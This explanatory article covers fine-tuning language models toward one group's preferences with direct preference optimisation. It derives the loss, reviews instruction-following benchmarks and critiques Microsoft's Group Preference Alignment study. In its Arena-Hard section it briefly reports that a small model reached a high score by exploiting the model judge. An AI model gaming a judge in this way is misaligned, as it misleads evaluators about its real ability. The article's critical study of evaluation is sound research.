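# Fine-tuning a language model toward one group's preferences with direct preference optimisation, and the effect on general instruction-following

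## How a model is trained on preferred and dispreferred responses, and how general ability is tested

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses. Each training example contains a prompt, a response that somebody preferred and one that they liked less, and training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. Developers mostly use DPO to make a chatbot more helpful to people in general, but the preferences can also come from one group, such as novice programmers, Republicans or readers in China. Training on one group's preferences produces a group-conditioned model, which answers as that group prefers.

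A model trained on a few thousand preference pairs to explain code gently to beginners may also become worse at keeping to a word limit or returning valid JSON. To check for such side effects, researchers compare the model's scores before and after training on an instruction-following benchmark, which is a fixed set of general requests unrelated to the group.

### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred (chosen) response and a dispreferred (rejected) response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO and described a simple way to collect these pairs, in which the model writes two responses to each prompt and people choose the one they prefer. Most popular datasets no longer rely on people for this choice. Lambert reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that a strong model usually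 rates the outputs of other models, and these ratings determine which response is chosen and which is rejected.

The "preferred" response in a pair is the one chosen by whoever labelled the pair. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, collected thousands of human votes on pairs of chatbot answers and found that people agreed with one another about 80% of the time. Some of the disagreement is surely noise from careless votes and near-ties, but some of it is a real difference in taste. When two groups have different tastes, pooling their votes hides the difference. If 90% of group A and 30% of group B prefer the first of two responses, and the groups have equal numbers of voters, that response gets 60% of the pooled votes. A model trained on the pooled votes then learns a mild preference for something that most of group B voted against.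 Training a model for group B therefore requires pairs labelled by group B, or by someone guessing what group B would choose.

A model learns from every difference between the two responses in a pair, including differences the researchers didn't intend to teach. If the answers that novices chose happen to be longer and more often correct as well as gentler, the model learns length and correctness along with gentleness. Researchers therefore often build contrastive pairs, in which the two responses differ mainly in the trait they want to teach. Lambert describes a related idea from general-purpose training, called "delta learning", in which the difference between the chosen and rejected responses matters more than which model wrote either. The developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, independently took their chosen responses from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and their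 rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion, so the responses in their pairs differ in general quality rather than in a single trait.

### From a choice to a loss

The algebra of DPO starts from a model of how people choose. Let $x$ stand for a prompt, $y$ for a response, and $r(x,y)$ for a reward, a number that expresses how much the people doing the choosing like that response to that prompt. Nobody observes the reward directly, only the choices. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard tool for turning paired comparisons into scores, connects the two:

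$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1, meaning that the reward for $y_1$ is higher by 1, gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to both rewards does not change it. In the earlier example, the gap is about 2.2 for group A and −0.85 for group B, while the pooled votes imply a gap of 0.41, which matches neither group's.

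Before DPO, developers fitted a separate reward model to the choices and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model earn high rewards from it. They also charged the model for drifting away from where it started. Write $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The goal is then

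$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from the dataset $D$ and over the responses that the model writes to them. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\left(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$ over the model's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The number $\beta$ (beta) sets how heavily divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was fitted on, and without the penalty, the model may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

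This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns it into minimising the average of $\log\left(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)-r/\beta$. Now define

$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where the sum runs over every possible response. Dividing $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ by $Z(x)$ gives a proper probability distribution, and the quantity to minimise becomes the divergence between $\pi$ and that distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which the model cannot influence. A divergence reaches its lowest value, zero, only when the two distributions are identical. So the best model is

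$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model takes the reference model's probabilities, scales each one up or down according to the response's reward, and then rescales them to sum to one. The smaller beta is, the more the rewards change the probabilities.

As it stands the formula is of little practical use, because nobody can add up $Z(x)$ over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues read the equation in the other direction. Write $\Delta^{*}(y)$ for the log-probability ratio (log-ratio for short), $\log\pi^{*}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is positive when the best model makes a response more probable than the reference model does. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

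$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\Delta^{*}(y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The reward is beta times a log-probability ratio, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between their rewards, so the awkward term cancels. What remains is the probability of a human choice written entirely in terms of two language models. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ of the model $\pi_\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the DPO loss:

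$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_w)-\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_l)\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\Delta_\theta(y)$ is the same log-ratio as before, with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^{*}$. The dataset $D$ now consists of preference pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). The expression inside the large round brackets is the margin. Training requires neither fitting a reward model nor generating text from the language model.

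Each training step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, with a strength of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. The push is strongest for pairs that the model still orders wrongly and almost zero for those it already orders correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version of the method without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

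### The loss in numbers

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so its logarithm is a sum of negative numbers. A log-probability of −50 is not unusual for a response of about fifty tokens. In an example pair with beta at 0.1, both responses start at −50.

| State of the model | Log-probability of chosen | Log-probability of rejected | Margin | Loss |
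|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (same as the reference model) | −50 | −50 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −48 | −60 | 1.2 | 0.263 |
| Both fall | −55 | −67 | 1.2 | 0.263 |

At the start of training both log-ratios are zero, so the margin is zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. Suppose training then works as intended, and the log-probability of the chosen response rises from −50 to −48 while that of the rejected one falls from −50 to −60. The log-ratios are now 2 and −10. Multiplied by a beta of 0.1, they become 0.2 and −1.0, so the margin is 1.2 and the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(1.2)$, or 0.263.

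If the two log-probabilities fall to −55 and −67 instead, the log-ratios are −5 and −17. The margin is again 1.2, and the loss is the same because it depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. Yet the chosen response is about 150 times less likely than before training. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often do fall, with the rejected response's falling further, and researchers have suspected that this damages behaviour not covered by any of the preference pairs.

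Beta affects how far the model must move from the reference model to reach a given margin on a pair. A margin of 1.2 requires a gap of 12 between the two log-ratios when beta is 0.1, and a gap of 2.4 when beta is 0.5. A higher beta therefore restrains the model, because the gradient shrinks at a smaller gap. But the loss uses the reference model only on the responses in the training pairs, so it has no term that limits how much the model changes on other prompts.

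### Supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a simpler method than DPO, trains a model to reproduce given responses token by token by raising their log-probability, with no rejected responses for contrast. DPO normally starts from a model that has already gone through SFT, and a frozen copy of that model serves as the reference. When no such model is available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fitting one to the chosen responses. SFT is also the obvious alternative to DPO for teaching a model a group's preferences, since one can train it on only the responses the group liked.

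Lambert's distinction between SFT and preference training suggests why most researchers still use preference pairs. SFT teaches a model the question-and-answer format and the basics of following instructions, while preference training shapes style and other qualities that people recognise more easily than they can specify. Groups' tastes differ largely in these qualities. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning that samples new responses during training does slightly better than DPO in several comparisons, but DPO remains widely used because it is simple, and the choice of data usually matters more than the choice of algorithm.

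Both SFT and DPO can update all of a model's weights or train only a small addition to them, as in low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps each large weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, $BA$. Training changes only $B$ and $A$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has nearly 17 million entries, a LoRA of rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. The additions for a whole model are called an adapter. The adapter takes up little storage, and switching it off restores the original model exactly, so DPO can use the same copy of the weights for its reference model.

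### Three ways to condition a model on a group

The most direct design gives each group its own adapter. The researcher runs DPO once on the pairs from novice programmers and once on those from experts, then loads the adapter that suits the person using the model. Training for one group cannot interfere with the other, because the adapters share no trained weights. Any off-target change, meaning a change in behaviour that the training was not supposed to cause, affects only the users of that adapter. However, each group needs enough pairs of its own, and ten groups require ten training runs.

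Alternatively, one model can serve all the groups if the prompt $x$ includes a description of the intended group, such as "the reader is a novice programmer". The loss stays the same. If two groups disagree about a pair of responses, the pair can appear in the training data under each group's description with opposite labels, and the model can lower the loss on both copies only by using the description. Groups with few pairs can benefit from training on preferences they share with other groups. The risk is that the description has too little effect, so that every group gets a blend of the groups' preferences, or that habits learned for one group appear when the prompt doesn't specify a group.

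Prompting tells an ordinary model who the reader is, or whose views to take, without changing its weights. A trained model ought to beat this baseline, but prompting, like training, can harm general ability. *Persistent Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) assigned eight fictional characters to seven models through the prompt and followed them over dialogues of more than 100 rounds. In most rounds, the models followed exact instructions less accurately in character than without a character. The character also faded as the dialogue went on, and it faded faster when users brought real tasks than when they asked the character about itself. A vampire or a talking computer is a more distracting role than "novice programmer", so the size of the effect may not carry over to social groups.

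### How general ability is tested

Training a model to behave as people want can reduce its general ability, a loss researchers call an "alignment tax". To detect this loss in instruction-following, they mostly use four benchmarks. IFEval and IFBench use a program to check the answers, while MT-Bench and Arena-Hard use another language model, called a model judge, to rate their quality.

IFEval contains only instructions that a short program can check, such as writing more than 400 words, using no commas, or putting the whole answer in JSON. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) defines 25 types of these instructions and provides 541 prompts, each with one or more of them. Prompt-level accuracy is the percentage of prompts for which the answer satisfies every instruction, while instruction-level accuracy is the percentage of individual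 instructions satisfied. Each has a strict and a loose version, making four figures in total. The loose version also accepts an answer that passes after the program removes bold and italic markers, the first line or the last line, so an opening like "Sure, here it is:" does not make a correct answer fail. It occasionally accepts a wrong answer, such as one that meets its word limit only after a line is removed. In late 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% on prompt-level strict accuracy, the harshest measure, and 85.4% on instruction-level loose accuracy, the most lenient. Two papers can therefore report "IFEval accuracy" figures eight points apart for the same model.

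IFBench follows IFEval's design but uses different constraints and prompts. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argued in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 templates, partly because developers generate training data from the same list. They wrote 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and added them to 300 real user prompts that they had held back from release. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both strong models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench, whereas some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval.

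The same paper contains a clear case of an alignment tax. Pyatkin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model for satisfying constraints. Its score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, but fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares open-ended answers with those of a baseline model. The trained model prioritised the constraint over the task. DPO does not always cause such a drop. An earlier stage of the same model's training used DPO on broad, general-purpose pairs and raised IFEval from 72.8 to 81.1 and AlpacaEval 2 from 12.4 to 33.5. If DPO on one group's pairs lowers such scores, the cause must be the pairs or the strength of the training, not the use of DPO alone.

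MT-Bench tests conversation with 80 questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote by hand, ten in each of eight categories including writing, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Every question has a follow-up, such as rewriting a travel post so that each sentence starts with the letter A. A judge model, originally GPT-4, usually grades each answer from 1 to 10, and the score is the average. Zheng and colleagues also found that when GPT-4 compared two very similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 wrongly preferred an answer padded with a reworded copy of its own list in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in only 9%. GPT-4 also favoured its own answers somewhat more than human voters did, but there was too little data to establish a bias.

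MT-Bench, with 80 questions and a coarse scale, separates models poorly. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) counted how many pairs of 20 leading models had non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the pairs, compared with 87.4% for their own benchmark, Arena-Hard.

Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard by filtering 200,000 public prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models. They grouped the prompts by topic, had GPT-4-Turbo rate each one for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and sampled 500 from the topics that rated well. The judge compares the tested model's answer with a fixed baseline model's and rates its preference on a five-point scale, once in each order to offset the position bias. This gives 1,000 judgments per model, which a Bradley-Terry fit converts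 into a win rate against the baseline. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 2 has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts. The hard prompts are almost evenly split between coding and mathematics, so that part of the test does not cover most users' everyday requests. The same paper showed that a small model can reach a high score by learning to exploit the judge.

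In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) repeatedly ran the GPT-4.1 judge on the same answers from two models to Arena-Hard's 500 hard prompts. Unchanged reruns moved the total by about one point on a 100-point scale. On 21.2% of the prompts the outcome switched between win, tie and loss, but these switches mostly cancelled out. Asking the judge for a bare verdict, with no reasoning and fewer instructions, lowered the total by about four points, as did replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an earlier set of runs. A one-point drop after fine-tuning is therefore no evidence of damage, and scores from papers that used different judges or judge prompts are hardly comparable. Model judges also label many preference pairs, so the same instability can affect training data. Clear-cut cases are fairly safe, since only about 5% of outcomes changed on a rerun where the judge had a strong preference,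 compared with 43% where it had called a tie.

The program-checked benchmarks have no judge noise, but their samples are small. A score near 80% on IFEval's 541 prompts has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and a score near 25% on IFBench's 300 prompts has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Scoring the same prompts before and after training reduces the uncertainty in the measured change if researchers compare the results prompt by prompt instead of comparing only the two averages.

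These benchmarks have become less useful with age, some more than others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months, so they no longer distinguish the best models. Scale AI's *MultiChallenge*, which presents a newer test of conversation, describes frontier models' results on MT-Bench as near-perfect. The leaderboard site LLM Stats put the top IFEval score at 95.0% in June 2026. IFBench leaves more room for improvement. On 2 December 2026, the comparison site Price Per Token listed a best score of 82.9% and an average of 50.0% over 242 models, using data from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Of the four benchmarks, IFBench and the second version of Arena-Hard are the informative ones for ranking current models.

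Saturation matters less when a benchmark is used to detect damage than when it is used to rank models, because damage is measured against the model's own starting score. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu model scored 81% on IFEval, so it had plenty of room to fall, and a ten-point drop would have been meaningful whatever the best model scored. The overfitting that Pyatkin and colleagues describe is the more serious worry, because a model trained heavily on IFEval's 25 templates might keep its score there while getting worse at constraints it has never practised. Running both benchmarks guards against missing that decline, and some researchers do so, as in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026).

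Scores from model judges are also harder to interpret for group-conditioned models, because they reflect both ability and taste. Suppose that expert programmers want terse answers and that DPO has taught a model to give them. A judge that prefers long, fully explained answers will score the model lower on Arena-Hard, even if it solves every problem as well as before. The drop would then reflect the intended change in style. IFEval and IFBench assess length and tone only where a prompt asks for them. A drop on Arena-Hard alone may therefore be only a matter of style, while a drop on both Arena-Hard and IFEval is much harder to attribute to style.

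## Novice and expert programmers, American and Chinese writers: Microsoft's Group Preference Alignment

In *Group Preference Alignment* (2025), Mondal, Stokes and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Maryland trained a separate model for each of four groups: novice programmers, expert programmers, and people in the United States and in China who had asked a chatbot for help with writing. They tested every model on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, and concluded that training improved the models for their groups without compromising general instruction-following.

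The preferences come from users' replies to a chatbot, so the project needed no annotators to label pairs. Several of the same researchers had tried this idea earlier in *WildFeedback* (2024). According to the published version (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), that method finds messages in which a user reacts to the previous response, classifies the reaction, and uses it to create a preferred and a dispreferred response. WildFeedback treats all users as one population, while Group Preference Alignment first divides them into groups and then looks for differences between the groups.

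### From chat logs to rubrics

The conversations come from two sources. Microsoft Copilot logs supplied 8,000 programming conversations, 5,800 from novices and 2,200 from experts. WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people shared in return for free access to GPT models, supplied 8,000 writing conversations from the US and 800 from China. It also supplied a second set of programming conversations, about 6,000 from experts and 2,000 from novices. Mondal and colleagues kept 10% of each set for testing.

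WildChat's metadata includes each user's location but not their expertise, so GPT-4o read each conversation and labelled the user as novice, intermediate, expert or unknown. The first author checked 100 conversations by hand and agreed closely with GPT-4o (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The labelling prompt describes novices as people who may ask vague or general questions, so an experienced programmer who asks a vague question could be labelled a novice.

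GPT-4o then read the user's next message after each response and judged whether the user was satisfied, dissatisfied or neither. A reply like "thanks, that fixed it" would count as satisfaction. This step is error-prone. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand as containing positive, negative or no feedback. The smaller GPT-4o-mini matched their labels for only 55% of user messages, even with an improved prompt. GPT-4o probably does better, but Mondal and colleagues report no check of its satisfaction labels against human ones. Praise can also be a poor sign of quality. In one of the two datasets that Liu and colleagues studied, many of the prompts that led to positive feedback were attempts to talk the model into harmful tasks, and users praised the model to encourage it.

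For every response with a positive or negative label, GPT-4o writes a short explanation of what the user wanted. The method sorts these explanations by group and by intent (the kind of request, such as debugging) and splits them into small batches. GPT-4o compares a batch from novices with a batch from experts, lists the aspects on which their preferences differ, and rates each difference from 1 (none) to 5 (stark). It repeats this for every pair of batches, revising the list as it goes. The aspects that score above a threshold become the rubric for that intent. If none do, the rubric stays empty, meaning that this kind of request needs no tailoring.

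The paper's introduction suggests that novice programmers need visual aids. In the Copilot logs, however, visual aids and examples scored low as differences between novices and experts, while specificity and error handling scored high.

Two checks give the rubrics some support. When Mondal and colleagues shuffled the expertise labels at random, GPT-4o produced far fewer valid rubric items, and none for some intents. The prompt therefore does not simply find differences between any two sets of text, although a model also decided which items were valid. In the second check, the first author, acting as an expert programmer, compared tailored and ordinary answers to ten prompts and preferred the ordinary answer for three. Ten prompts and one judge, who was not independent, are too little evidence to set the threshold, but the result fits the idea that some requests are better answered without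 tailoring.

### Building the pairs

A chat log normally contains one response to each message, but DPO needs two, so Mondal and colleagues pair each real response that drew a reaction with a synthetic one. The reaction determines which of the two is the chosen response and which group's rubric the synthetic response must follow.

| User | Reaction to the real response | Chosen response | Rejected response |
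|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Satisfied | Real | Synthetic, in the expert style |
| Novice | Dissatisfied | Synthetic, in the novice style | Real |
| Expert | Satisfied | Real | Synthetic, in the novice style |
| Expert | Dissatisfied | Synthetic, in the expert style | Real |

In one of the paper's examples, a novice setting up Docker, a tool for packaging software, asks how to use a settings file called .env with it. The chatbot answers that the file stores environment variables. Suppose the user replies, "I still don't know where to put it." GPT-4o marks the chatbot's answer as unsatisfactory. A model then answers the same question under the novice rubric, which calls for basic explanations and step-by-step guidance. The new answer is a numbered list that starts with putting the file in the same folder as the Docker Compose file, then writing one setting per line. This list becomes the chosen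 response, and the short definition becomes the rejected one.

If the user had replied, "Great, that makes sense," the short definition would be the chosen response. The rejected response would be a new answer written under the expert rubric, perhaps about which value Docker uses when two settings conflict.

The prompt for the synthetic response contains the conversation, the user's message and the rubric, but not the original response or the user's complaint. The model therefore writes a new answer instead of editing the old one, and the two can differ in length, accuracy and content as well as style, so they are not a contrastive pair in the strict sense. Because the model doesn't see the complaint, its answer for a dissatisfied novice follows what novices generally want and may miss what bothered that particular user.

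The paper also doesn't make clear whether the synthetic responses were written by GPT-4o, which wrote the rubrics, or by the small model being trained. If it was GPT-4o, many of the chosen responses came from a much stronger model than the one learning from them.

Users complain far more often than they give praise, so the four cases in the table are unlikely to be equally common. *WildReward* (2026), a project that trains reward models on users' reactions, sampled 10,000 exchanges from WildChat. About 82% of the follow-up messages contained no explicit feedback, 17% contained negative feedback, and roughly 1% contained positive feedback. At that ratio, the real response would be the rejected one in more than nine pairs out of ten, and almost everything the model learned to imitate would be synthetic. Mondal and colleagues don't report the split in their data, and Copilot's users may praise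 it more often than WildChat's users do.

To check the synthetic responses, the researchers had a model discard any that were toxic or satisfied fewer than two aspects of the rubric. Retraining on the remainder barely changed the results. In the US writing test, for example, the win rate against the untrained model was 61.9% with the filter and 62.2% without it. This suggests that most synthetic responses followed their rubrics, but it does not show whether the users would have liked or disliked them.

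Mondal and colleagues trained two open models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion), separately for each group. They updated the full models instead of adding adapters, and made three passes through the data with beta at 0.1 and a low learning rate of 0.0000005.

### Does each group dislike what the other likes?

Group Preference Alignment assumes that a novice who was satisfied with an answer would have disliked one written for experts. But a rubric records where two groups differ, and both groups can want the same thing to different degrees.

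In the paper's own examples, the preferences inferred for the expert and the novice are nearly the same. Both users ask debugging questions, receive generic advice and reply that they have already checked that. The paper gives the expert's inferred preference as "more detailed explanation beyond the obvious suggestions" and the novice's as "deeper analysis rather than generic debugging tips". An answer that satisfied the expert would probably have satisfied the novice as well.

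Some items in the writing rubrics look opposed. US users like detailed historical accounts with personal anecdotes, while Chinese users prefer straightforward summaries. Other items differ in degree. Both groups enjoy humorous titles and value cultural resonance, but Chinese users place more emphasis on playful text and poetic elements.

In the closest thing to a direct test, Mondal and colleagues used prompting instead of training. They put a rubric into the prompt and had GPT-4o judge the answers to 50 prompts per group, for users in the US, India and China. With the group's own rubric, the answers beat the base model's 64.1% of the time for the US, 61.8% for India and 58.2% for China. With another group's rubric, the win rates ranged from 28.8% (the US rubric for Indian users) to 51.3% (the Indian rubric for Chinese users). Each figure has a sampling error of about 14 points either way,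 so only the 28.8% is clearly below half among the six mismatched cases. A separate table gives 39.2% instead of 51.3% for the Indian rubric with Chinese users, which shows how unstable the numbers are. It is also not entirely clear from the paper whether the mismatched answers were compared with the base model's or with those written using the group's own rubric. Another group's style seems not to improve the answers and occasionally to make them clearly worse, which is a weaker effect than the one assumed in building the preference pairs.

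The evidence for programmers comes from two novices and four experts, who each saw two answers to each of 30 programming questions, one tailored to novices and one to experts, and chose the answer that suited them better. Mondal and colleagues write that both groups mostly preferred the version for their own level. They report the agreement between participants and GPT-4o (81.2% for novices and 73.5% for experts), but not how often participants chose their own version. Even a strong preference for that version would show only that participants found it better than the other one.

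If the assumption fails for a pair, DPO teaches the model to avoid something that the group wants or doesn't mind. For example, error handling scored as a strong difference between novices and experts, presumably because experts ask for it more, but a novice gains nothing from a model that has learned to leave it out. The harm is probably small, because the assumption affects only the pairs from satisfied users, which are likely to be rare.

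### How far the models moved toward each group

Mondal and colleagues asked GPT-4o to imagine itself as a member of the group and pick the better of two answers. They showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They compared the fine-tuned models with the starting model under four conditions: with no special prompt (the base model), with a prompt to tailor its answer to the group, with a prompt containing its own guess at what the group wants, and with a prompt containing the extracted rubric. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses for the fine-tuned Llama models. Most of the remaining comparisons were ties.

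| Opponent | Novices (Copilot) | Experts (Copilot) | US (WildChat) | China (WildChat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.3 / 25.9 | 53.2 / 40.6 | 55.0 / 26.5 | 55.2 / 20.8 |
| Persona prompt | 71.0 / 27.8 | 58.8 / 40.6 | 77.0 / 21.5 | 35.2 / 40.8 |
| Prompt with guessed criteria | 66.9 / 32.2 | 59.7 / 39.8 | 85.0 / 14.5 | 28.2 / 54.9 |
| Prompt with extracted rubric | 63.1 / 36.6 | 53.1 / 38.4 | 85.5 / 14.0 | 39.4 / 40.8 |

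The novice model's result is the most convincing because it beats every opponent by a wide margin. The expert model's lead over the base model is much smaller. The paper doesn't give the number of test prompts used to calculate these percentages, but their rounding suggests about 320 for novices, 350 for experts, 200 for the US and only 71 for China. On 350 prompts, a lead of 12.5 points has a sampling error of about 10 points.

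In the US column, the fine-tuned model has win rates of 85% against the prompted models, but against the base model it wins 55% and loses 26.5%. The gap is probably because the prompts made the answers worse. The rubric prompt alone lost to the base model, with 45.5% wins and 53.5% losses. The 85% win rates are therefore weak evidence of what the training achieved, and the comparison with the base model is a fairer measure.

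The China model beats the base model but not prompting. It clearly loses to the prompt with guessed criteria, and its comparisons with the other two prompts are too close to call on 71 test cases. Mondal and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data, since only 720 of the 800 Chinese conversations were available for training. The WildChat programming results support that explanation. With about 2,000 novice conversations instead of 5,800, the novice model lost to the rubric prompt by 44.2% to 55.8%, counting only verdicts in which the judge was confident. Rubric prompting levels off with less data. Its win rate against the base model rose from 34% with 100 conversations to 53% with 500, and stayed near 57% from about 1,000 onwards.

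Gemma gave similar results. Its novice version beat the base model by 68.4% to 29.5% and its expert version by 59.7% to 40.3%. In both model families the expert version improved less on the base model, and Mondal and colleagues infer that ordinary models already lean toward expert and Western preferences. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o's portrayal of a novice is easier to satisfy, because "novice" suggests an obvious style (numbered steps and simple words) and "expert" doesn't.

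A wider weakness of the evaluation is its reliance on GPT-4o, which labelled the users' satisfaction, inferred their reasons, wrote the rubrics and then simulated the users in the final test. A model trained toward GPT-4o's picture of a novice should do well when GPT-4o simulates one. The human study is somewhat reassuring, because its participants usually picked the same answer as GPT-4o. But they compared a novice version with an expert version, so the study didn't test whether real programmers prefer either one to the base model's answer. For writing, two annotators from India and two from the US rated 40 conversations and agreed with GPT-4o in 78.5% and 68.5% of cases, respectively. The study had no Chinese annotators. Mondal and colleagues added all of this human evidence for the published version, after their March 2025 preprint.

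Another test used WildChat programming questions where a user had been dissatisfied with an answer. Answers generated with the rubric in the prompt beat the base model's answers 69.6% of the time. But the judge was told to pick the answer that differed most from the one the user had disliked, which rewards almost any change. The test also compared only the prompted version of the method with the base model.

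### DPO compared with KTO

Another training method, KTO, uses single responses labelled good or bad instead of pairs, and makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. The satisfaction labels in chat logs already have that form, so a researcher could train on the logs without synthetic responses. Mondal and colleagues tried KTO on the Copilot data, with and without the synthetic examples.

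| Training | Wins against the base model |
|---|---|
| KTO on real responses only | 53.41% |
| KTO on real and synthetic responses | 67.63% |
| DPO on pairs of real and synthetic responses | 73.36% |

DPO beat KTO on real responses 70.61% of the time and KTO with synthetic examples 61.46% of the time. The paper doesn't state which group these figures cover. The 73.36% figure is almost exactly the novice model's win rate after removing ties, so the comparison probably concerns novices.

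Adding synthetic responses raised KTO's win rate by about 14 points, while switching from KTO to DPO added only about 6 more. Those 6 points may not come from the change in objective. Mondal and colleagues used identical settings for both methods and present this as a fair comparison, but a learning rate that suits DPO may not suit KTO.

The model learned very little from the real responses and their labels without synthetic data. Liu and colleagues similarly concluded that, for users in general, training a model toward responses that users praised and away from those they complained about can make it worse. The logs are therefore useful mainly as a source of rubrics, and the model learns the group's style from text that another model, or the model itself, wrote to match those rubrics.

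### What happened to general ability

Mondal and colleagues report general benchmark results only for the Llama models. On Arena-Hard, they compared each fine-tuned model directly with the base model, so equal ability would give a margin of zero.

| Model | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard wins | Losses | Ties | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.32 | | | | |
| Novice | 8.33 | 49.11% | 39.10% | 8.62% | +10.01 |
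| Expert | 8.21 | 47.89% | 42.88% | 6.41% | +5.01 |
| US | 8.26 | 47.56% | 43.80% | 8.64% | +3.76 |
| China | 8.30 | 48.49% | 38.34% | 9.02% | +10.15 |

The preprint has the same figures. Three of the four Arena-Hard rows add up to about 3 to 4 points less than 100%, with no explanation. If every missing verdict were a loss, the margins would shrink to +6.8 for novices, +2.2 for experts and +6.0 for China.

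The paper gives no error estimates, but the table contains enough to work them out. Score each of the 500 prompts as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. If $w$ and $l$ are the proportions of wins and losses, the standard error of the margin is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{w+l-(w-l)^2}{500}}$$

For the novice model, $w+l$ is 0.882 and $(w-l)^2$ is 0.010, so the standard error is about 0.042, or 4.2 points. The 95% interval is about twice that, or roughly 8 points either way. The other three models have nearly the same error. Arena-Hard normally judges each prompt twice, with the answers in both orders. This would narrow the interval somewhat, but to no less than about 6 points either way, because both verdicts concern the same two answers.

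With an error of 8 points, the novice and China models are only just distinguishable from the base model, and the expert and US models are not. After a standard correction for testing four models, even the novice and China gains fall slightly short of statistical significance. The calculation also leaves out chance variation between training runs, which can't be measured from a single run per group.

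MT-Bench is even less informative here. Its largest change is the expert model's drop of 0.11. If the score on a typical question changes by about one point in either direction after training, the average over 80 questions has an error of about 0.2, so all four differences are within that error.

"Does not compromise" can therefore mean that, given the intervals, any of the four models is unlikely to have lost more than about 5 or 6 points of margin on Arena-Hard, even with the missing verdicts counted as losses. A margin of −6 corresponds to winning 47% of comparisons instead of 50%, with ties split equally. This is evidence against serious damage, but only of the kind a model judge notices in open-ended answers. Mondal and colleagues ran neither IFEval nor IFBench, so a decline in following exact instructions could have gone unnoticed.

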